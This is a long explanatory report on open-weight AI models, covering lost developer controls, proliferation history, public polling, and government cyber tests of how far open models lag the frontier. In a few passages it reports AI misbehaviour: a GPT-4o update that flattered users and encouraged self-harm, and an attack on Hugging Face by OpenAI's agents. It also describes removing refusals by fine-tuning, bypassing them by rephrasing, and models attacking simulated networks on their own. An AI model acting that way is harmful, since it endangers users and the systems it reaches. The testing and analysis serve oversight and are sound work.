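# The spread of open-weight AI models: safety worries, cited harms and policy responses

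## What is an open-weight model, and what changes once it is published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights, so others can use the model only through the developer's service or an authorised host. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are closed, while DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 are open-weight. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, which means the most capable models existing at a given date. Publishing weights lets researchers and companies anywhere study a model and build on it, but it also removes most of the developer's means of limiting harm.

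The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to common ground among scientists. It was written with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It describes open weights as benefiting research and commerce, especially for people with few resources. It also warns that outsiders can remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one, that monitoring its use is harder, and that nobody can reverse its release. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open whether these risks justify limits on publication.

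### Training, running and changing a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, a computer feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A language model is usually trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After billions or trillions of examples, the same set of weights can produce a legal summary or a working computer program. Nobody programmed these abilities by hand, and researchers still have a poor understanding of which weights are responsible for what.

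This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. In this stage, developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are a model-level safeguard, which means they are stored in the weights and copied with them.

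Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights into a computer's memory and passing the user's text through them. This doesn't change the weights and costs far less than training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general model to legal drafting, medical note-taking or a minority language, but it can also undo a model's refusals. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This can transfer abilities from a closed model to an open one without anyone publishing the closed model's weights.

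Most people use AI models as part of a larger system. In ChatGPT, for instance, OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Filters, monitoring and account bans are system-level safeguards, which work only while the developer or a host controls access. A developer that publishes a model's weights releases the model without the system around it.

### Open weights and open source

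Most open-weight models are not open source, though companies and newspapers often call them that. *The Open Source AI Definition*, published by the Open Source Initiative, reserves the term for releases that include the weights and the code and "data information" behind them. It does not require the full dataset. According to the notes to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a developer may describe data it cannot share, so that others can combine the published code with their own data.

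Few prominent releases meet even that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition requires. Some models are fully open. A Swiss public consortium, for example, trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Without data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild a model from scratch or check what went into it.

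*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the weights matter more for safety than the parts left unpublished, because they are what a person needs to repurpose a model. It also argues that licences are a weak substitute for control. Some developers forbid certain uses in their licences, as Meta does with Llama, but these terms are hard to enforce. The paper cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

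Closed models also vary in how much access users get. Some companies offer a model only through an app. Others let outside programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API), and some of those also let customers fine-tune the model through the API. In each case the weights stay on servers that the company or its host controls, so the company can still see the traffic and cut it off.

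### The controls a developer gives up

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), developers of closed models rely on a combination of protections, most of which depend on controlling access. The table shows what happens to each protection once a model's weights are published.

| Control | With a closed model | After publication |
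|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Separate programs screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones | Anyone who runs a copy can switch the filters off |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for signs of abuse in the traffic | The developer cannot see what people do on their own machines |
| Identity checks | The developer can ask who a customer is before granting access | Anyone who has a copy can pass it on |
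| Bans | The developer can close an account that breaks its rules | There is no account to close |
| Patches | One update reaches every user | Each holder of a copy decides whether to install the update |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off or restore an earlier version | Existing copies go on working |

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the last two rows. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which by Casper and colleagues' count was drawing more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have offered a corrected file but could not have replaced the copies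 people had already downloaded.

Weights are data, so a copy works exactly as well as the original, needs no connection to the developer, and can move between private computers without leaving a public trace. Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant obstacle for many casual wrongdoers. A determined person can still get the file from someone who stored or reposted it.

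Some protections survive publication. A model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests remains in the weights until somebody removes it, and researchers are still studying how resistant to removal it can be made. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can also filter and monitor use of that service, but users can avoid those controls by running their own copy.

Users sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards and obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. But the developer can learn from these failures and respond to them, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to make nearly all its safety decisions before release. This is the argument for staged release, in which a developer first gives access to vetted testers and publishes the weights later, if at all.

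### Two meanings of "unsafe"

People who call a model unsafe may mean that it can be used maliciously or that it can malfunction. In malicious use, a person employs the model for fraud, a cyberattack or making a weapon. In a malfunction, the model behaves badly although nobody intends harm. It may invent facts, write faulty code or, in the scenarios that worry some researchers most, act outside anyone's control. Bengio and colleagues treat the two separately, and put effects on jobs and human autonomy in a further category of systemic risks. Separating malicious use from malfunction is useful because a model that faithfully carried out every instruction would also serve a criminal well.

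Once a model's weights are published, the main change for malicious use is that the developer's filters, bans and monitoring no longer apply and refusals become easier to remove. The effect on malfunctions is less clear. More people can examine the model, so someone is more likely to find a flaw, but companies that build products on it inherit its flaws, and no one can make them install a fix. Fine-tuning can also introduce flaws. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training in ways that standard tests often did not detect.

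### Proliferation

In AI policy, proliferation means the spread of a model or an ability to more and more people, by publication, leak, theft or imitation. Markus Anderljung and co-authors used the word in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper that called on governments to oversee the most capable models. They described three problems for regulators:

- **Unexpected capabilities:** dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, even after release.
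- **Deployment safety:** developers cannot reliably prevent a model in use from causing harm.
- **Proliferation:** models can spread rapidly, which makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable.

On proliferation, they argue that far more people could afford to misuse one of the most advanced models than to create one. Training such a model in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, while running it cost vastly less. Publishing the weights gives anyone with the necessary hardware access at once. Even when a developer kept its weights private, competitors commonly reproduced or improved on its new results within one to two years. A thief could also take a model before its developer released it.

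The paper's examples show how much the speed varies. Nvidia published StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces, in February 2019, and fake social media accounts using its pictures were discovered the same year. An outside group needed about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT, but their model was less capable than the larger one. Anderljung and co-authors cautioned that these cases were not necessarily typical and that some were beneficial or benign.

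Proliferation makes the other two problems worse. If testing misses a dangerous ability, the developer may not learn how important it was to contain the model until copies have spread. The paper still called open release a potentially important public good. It asked for restraint with frontier models in particular, and compared this to how security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the affected company has had time to fix it.

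The co-authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, companies with a commercial interest in how governments treat their competitors. In a short summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that this would raise suspicions of bias and called the suspicion healthy. Their possible bias does not affect the basic mechanism, which is that running a model is cheaper than training it.

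Since 2023, training costs have risen to hundreds of millions of dollars, which widens the gap between those who can build a frontier model and those who can use one. Distillation has also become more effective, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The public evidence therefore suggests that weights spread mainly because developers choose to publish them.

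### Who publishes strong models now

Most of the leading publishers are Chinese. In early November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranked it first among open-weight models on December 3, about three months behind the best closed models. The other well-known Chinese publishers are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that handled the most text in August 2026. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

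Amazon's Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model, and Raschka placed it about six months behind the frontier. *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, says that Amazon's earlier closed models had performed unremarkably and that growing competition among open models pushed the company to publish Ergo. Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also released open-weight models.

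Downloading such a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, concluded that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has essentially no chance of running it. The chip maker AMD tested the previous version, Kimi K3, on eight of its data-centre processors.

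That expense keeps the largest models off ordinary home computers, but it is a small fraction of what training costs, and people can run open-weight models on rented cloud machines. The expense probably holds back a lone amateur much more than a company, a well-funded criminal group or a state. This barrier doesn't apply to smaller open-weight models. Mozilla describes one that fits on a mobile phone and diagnoses disease in cassava leaves for East African farmers without a network signal.

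## How did the spread of open models become a public worry?

Worry about published model weights began among AI developers in 2019 and reached the US Congress in 2023. By 2026 it had become part of wider public unease about AI. The fears changed from fake news articles to biological weapons, Chinese competition and automated hacking. Polls show that most Americans want powerful AI tested before release, but very few polls have included questions specifically about open models.

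### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. It published a much smaller version but held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion weights. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) recounts that the company was concerned people would use the system for "malicious purposes", such as writing misleading news articles, impersonating others, and automating spam and abuse.

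OpenAI published larger versions in steps over the following nine months and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University had built and released a model of the same size. Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. Others thought the delay was useful practice for handling more dangerous models in the future.

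The predicted flood of fake text did not visibly follow the full release, but the episode made publication a safety decision that researchers argued about. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed machine learning researchers and found that those who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to support reviewing work before publication.

### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

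OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Meta shared LLaMA's weights, but only with approved researchers. In early March 2023, someone posted a download link for the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread from there.

In June 2023, the leaders of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's LLaMA model. They feared it could be used for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and violations of privacy, and pointed out that it would write a type of scam message that ChatGPT refused to write. They also asked how Meta had assessed the risks before distributing the model so widely.

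The letter had no legal force, and Meta moved further towards openness. In July it released Llama 2, which most companies and individuals could download and use under Meta's licence. Critics had been able to blame the spread of LLaMA's weights on poor security, but now they were objecting to a deliberate policy.

### The protest at Meta and Mozilla's letter

On September 29, 2023, a small group of protesters organised by Holly Elmore gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco and accused the company of "irreversible proliferation". Llama 2's abilities were modest, and the protesters were mainly worried about later models. They argued that if Meta kept releasing its models' weights, it would one day publish something dangerous and be unable to take it back. Meta kept its policy and released Llama 3 the following spring.

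Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an open letter taking the opposite view on October 31, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They argued that public access lets independent researchers find flaws and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology, and that it was naive to think only tight proprietary control could protect society.

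Experts still disagree about open models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes one critic who called open-source AI "uniquely dangerous" and others who saw it as a check on large technology firms. It also cites an online poll in which AI experts were split even on whether to ban future open-source models that could be used to create weapons of mass destruction.

### DeepSeek R1

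In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at the time on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also offered a free chat app, which became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. On January 27, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that cheaper models would reduce demand for its chips.

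American politicians worried about losing the country's lead in AI. Privacy regulators worried that DeepSeek's app sent users' data to China. Italy blocked the app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. Much of this alarm had little to do with open weights, since people who run DeepSeek's R1 model on their own machines don't send the company any data.

Many users seem to have understood the difference between using a Chinese model and using Chinese servers. *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* (Jiang, 2025) reported on a survey by the consultancy Artificial Analysis of more than 1,000 AI users. It found that 71% of American respondents and 87% of those in the European Union were willing to adopt Chinese language models. More than half in both places would use them only on non-Chinese infrastructure. The respondents already used AI, so the figures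 do not describe the general public.

R1 also put pressure on American companies to publish more. Within days of the market fall, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models that August. The worry that China is ahead has persisted. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of US adults on June 22–28, 2026, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, and 33% were not sure.

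### GLM-5.2 and the summer of 2026

Hacking became the next worry after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026. Two security companies found it comparable to leading American models on some cybersecurity tests. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals, and Travis Lanham of Armadin warned that an attacker could run it without safeguards or monitoring by any provider.

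Forum posts show that criminals were interested in the model, which is weaker evidence than a record of successful attacks. The specialists also work for companies that sell protection against hackers. But Baker played down the immediate danger, telling Axios that much of the AI-generated malware found in real use was not very good and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI at scale.

By July, the worry had become a dispute about national policy. Press reports said some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Thirty-two companies and industry groups, including Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Mozilla, responded on July 24 with a joint statement, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories conceded that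 open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a prohibition, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

Three days later Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States, and he thought it didn't matter whether such a model had open weights. Both companies had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

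### Polls that asked about open models

At least two polls have directly measured American public opinion on open models. Both were sponsored by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for stricter rules on AI. AI Impacts, a research group, calls AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

The first poll appeared in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters on September 2–6, 2023, and found that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it. The institute avoided the word "weights" because it expected few respondents to know the term.

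The second, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, questioned 1,053 people on May 3, most likely in 2024. It defined open-source models as ones "where the code is public, so anyone can use and alter them". Respondents then read that supporters believe open models spread the power and benefits of AI among the masses, while opponents say bad actors could use them to build biological weapons or spread propaganda. Asked "Should we open source powerful AI models?", 15% said yes, 56% said no and 29% did not know. Republicans were the most opposed, at 74%, compared with 48% of Democrats.

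These results suggest that Americans who hear the basic arguments lean against publishing powerful models. They are weaker evidence of what people would want in practice, because the question left open how powerful a model had to be and omitted the fact that people could already download capable ones. A biological weapon is also easier to picture than widely shared benefits. Support was lower in the second poll than in the first, but the samples and probably the wording differed, so this does not establish a trend.

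A third AIPI poll, in June 2024, covered a closely related question. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. The poll described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. That wording probably raised the figures, since few people would want terrorists to have such tools.

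No poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked the public directly about open weights. Earlier polls may no longer reflect public opinion, because the models people can download today are far more capable than those of 2024 and most of the best are Chinese.

### What polls about testing can show

Recent surveys cover AI safety in general. They include the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

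| Sponsor | Sample and dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation | 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11, 2026 | Should government safety review of the most advanced models before release be required or voluntary? | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Verasight, a survey company that paid for its own poll | 1,690 adults, June 18–19, 2026 | Should the federal government have authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk? | 80% support |
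| Demand Progress, which campaigns on technology policy | 2,000 adults, September 6–11, 2025 | Could AI be used dangerously in the next few years, for instance to develop weapons or blackmail users? | 63% yes, 17% no |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, run by a university | 1,202 adults, September 24–27, 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

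Public demand for some kind of check on powerful AI looks solid. Verasight and Quinnipiac, which do not campaign on the issue, found at least as much support as the groups that do. Support also remained high when the question was reworded. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked about federal oversight in eight ways, most of which included an opposing argument, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

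The Demand Progress question is less informative because it covered only whether AI "could" be used dangerously and included frightening examples. Respondents could answer yes even if they thought such uses very unlikely.

None of the four results in the table shows that people want to limit open weights. A developer can test a model, pass a government review and then publish the weights, so people who support testing may not object to open release. Many respondents were probably thinking of services such as ChatGPT. The questions did not mention that a developer cannot take back published weights, which might have increased support for strict review, or that strict review might leave researchers and small companies with fewer free models, which might have reduced it. A federal power to block releases also would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China.

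Poll answers can also change a lot depending on the alternatives offered. In AIPI's 2026 survey, 57% of voters supported banning new data centres in their community when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative included safeguards. Opposition to open models might also fall if a poll offered staged release as an option.

Few people follow these questions closely. When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. In September 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a poll of 1,502 registered voters, who ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate and an opponent of the AI industry, had launched the new organisation that commissioned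 the poll. The result is more credible because such a sponsor had little reason to want AI ranked last.

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Misuse by people is also the danger that publishing weights most clearly increases.

### Why the worry reaches closed models too

In an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans said that AI as a whole was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The spread of open models gives them a reason to care about closed models they may never use.

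When a closed developer reaches a new level of ability, competitors learn that it is attainable. They can pursue it through their own research, and sometimes by distilling the closed model's outputs, and some then publish their weights. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities in July 2026. If that lag holds, a dangerous skill that testers find in a closed model in January could be available for download by August.

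A closed developer's safeguards therefore only delay misuse. Even if the developer screens every request and bans every abuser, those measures will not apply to somebody else's open model with the same abilities. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, has said the company would probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable, one of the strongest closed models, before the end of 2026. So a government deciding whether a closed model is safe also has to consider what will happen when people can get similar abilities without the safeguards.

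This reasoning depends on the lag staying short. Competitors may match a closed model on tests before they match it in real use, and the largest open models are expensive to run. A lag of months also gives software companies time to find and fix flaws with the closed model before attackers have anything as good.

It also doesn't follow that careful developers should slow down, because if they did so alone, less careful companies or authoritarian governments might take the lead. Amodei fears that outcome most. But by the end of September 2026, after a series of security breaches that included an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, he had promised to slow Anthropic's development of its most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

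## How long does it take for frontier capabilities to become freely downloadable?

The best open-weight models of 2026 have matched closed models released roughly three to seven months earlier. This lag is usually longer on tasks that require hours of independent work than on short questions. It has shrunk since 2025 for hacking skills but has changed little for general ability.

### How researchers measure lag

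Researchers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tests, then counting the months between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to score at least as well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, came out in mid-June 2026 and scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level in early March, so the lag was 3.4 months. The lag doesn't measure how much better the newest closed models are. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 when GLM-5.2 came out.

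Researchers can also start from a closed model and measure how long it takes for an open model to match it, as AISI, the British government's testing institute, did in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The lag can't yet be measured for closed models that no open model has matched, and leaving them out makes the average look too short.

### AISI's estimate for hacking

The most detailed public estimate is in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The tasks ranged in difficulty from ones suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge to eight that would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

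At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, in February 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI then used "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attack skills) that imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a little under seven months earlier.

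The "4 to 7 months" figure combines two results for GLM-5.2, which trailed the best closed models by four months on narrow tasks and by seven on a long attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro trailed the best by more than seven months.

For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Those tests were internal, so it is hard for outsiders to check how much the gap has narrowed. AISI also considers its range results weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks, because it has only a few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or long-term planning.

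The open models were also much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. A full-length attempt at the range cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, and someone who rents hardware to run an open model may pay more or less.

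### American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills resembled those of Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored within about two points of GLM-5.2 on every software, science and mathematics test.

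GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February but was still well behind the best closed models available in June. CAISI measured the gap with ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a known flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. The score measures how far it gets towards full control. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 57%.

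In July 2026 the two governments' institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before the company published the model's weights. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Shen (2026) reported that the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76%. Those models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

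The best American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", while Kimi K3 averaged 17 and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment, probably because the set-ups differed. Scores are therefore comparable only within one report. The joint assessment was also preliminary, and its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability was based on ExploitBench alone.

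### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the hardest range

Moonshot AI's next model did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on December 8, 2026, compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the institute's older ones. Claude Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier of June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out four months later, in October, and its weights followed in November. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" while the hacking ability of downloadable models had risen.

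The simplest of the new ranges, "Doing Life", imitates a small company that has followed basic security advice and has antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but failed. With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be luck, so the results don't establish that Kimi is better, but they do support the view that the two models are about equally good.

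Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, but AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. Both models used the same hacking tools. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but tested Kimi as Moonshot AI offers it. Kimi did not refuse any requests. No human defenders were watching the simulated networks, and AISI cautioned that the results did not necessarily mean either model could break into a well-defended network.

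Neither model beat AISI's hardest range, "Zero Energy". Most ranges contain a route that the designers planted for the attacker to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with no planted route, whose design went through a security review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, however, broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before a technical problem stopped its last attempt, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

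GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that AISI had again switched off the safeguards and used no defenders.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier in 2027. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is consistent with that. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, so an equally capable open model would arrive between March and June 2027.

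### Lag in other abilities

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, the group found that leading open-weight models were an average of three months behind the frontier on this index. By May 2026 the lag was four months, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as a slight widening. The gap in scores was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

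Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the index placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind in October 2026, before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

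| Abilities tested | Who measured it, and when | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the leading models | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| General | yaroslavvb, June 2026, from Artificial Analysis scores | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| General | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
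| Visual reasoning | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Leading models | About 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking | AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 to 5 months, by release dates |

The estimates for general ability range from three to about six months, and those for hacking and visual reasoning from four to about seven.

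Even for a single model, the estimates differ a lot. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the frontier on Artificial Analysis's tests and about six months behind on CAISI's. Using 2025 data, AISI similarly found a lag of four months on the Artificial Analysis index and up to eight on tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. AISI suggested that the difference may arise because developers who are behind tune their models more heavily for well-known tests, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

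These figures also describe the largest open-weight models, which need data-centre hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. People who run models at home therefore wait longer than companies that can rent servers.

### Why test scores can mislead

Some tests make open models look better than they are. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91% for both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a private test, in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in its training data, but they can't do this for a private one. GPQA is also nearly solved, so strong models all score near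 the top.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspected that Moonshot AI had tuned Kimi K3 to popular tests at the expense of its wider ability. He also thinks open models often generalise less well to unfamiliar problems. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot AI, but CAISI's private test is consistent with his view. A single figure for the gap also hides how much it varies between abilities, as Lambert (2026) argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*.

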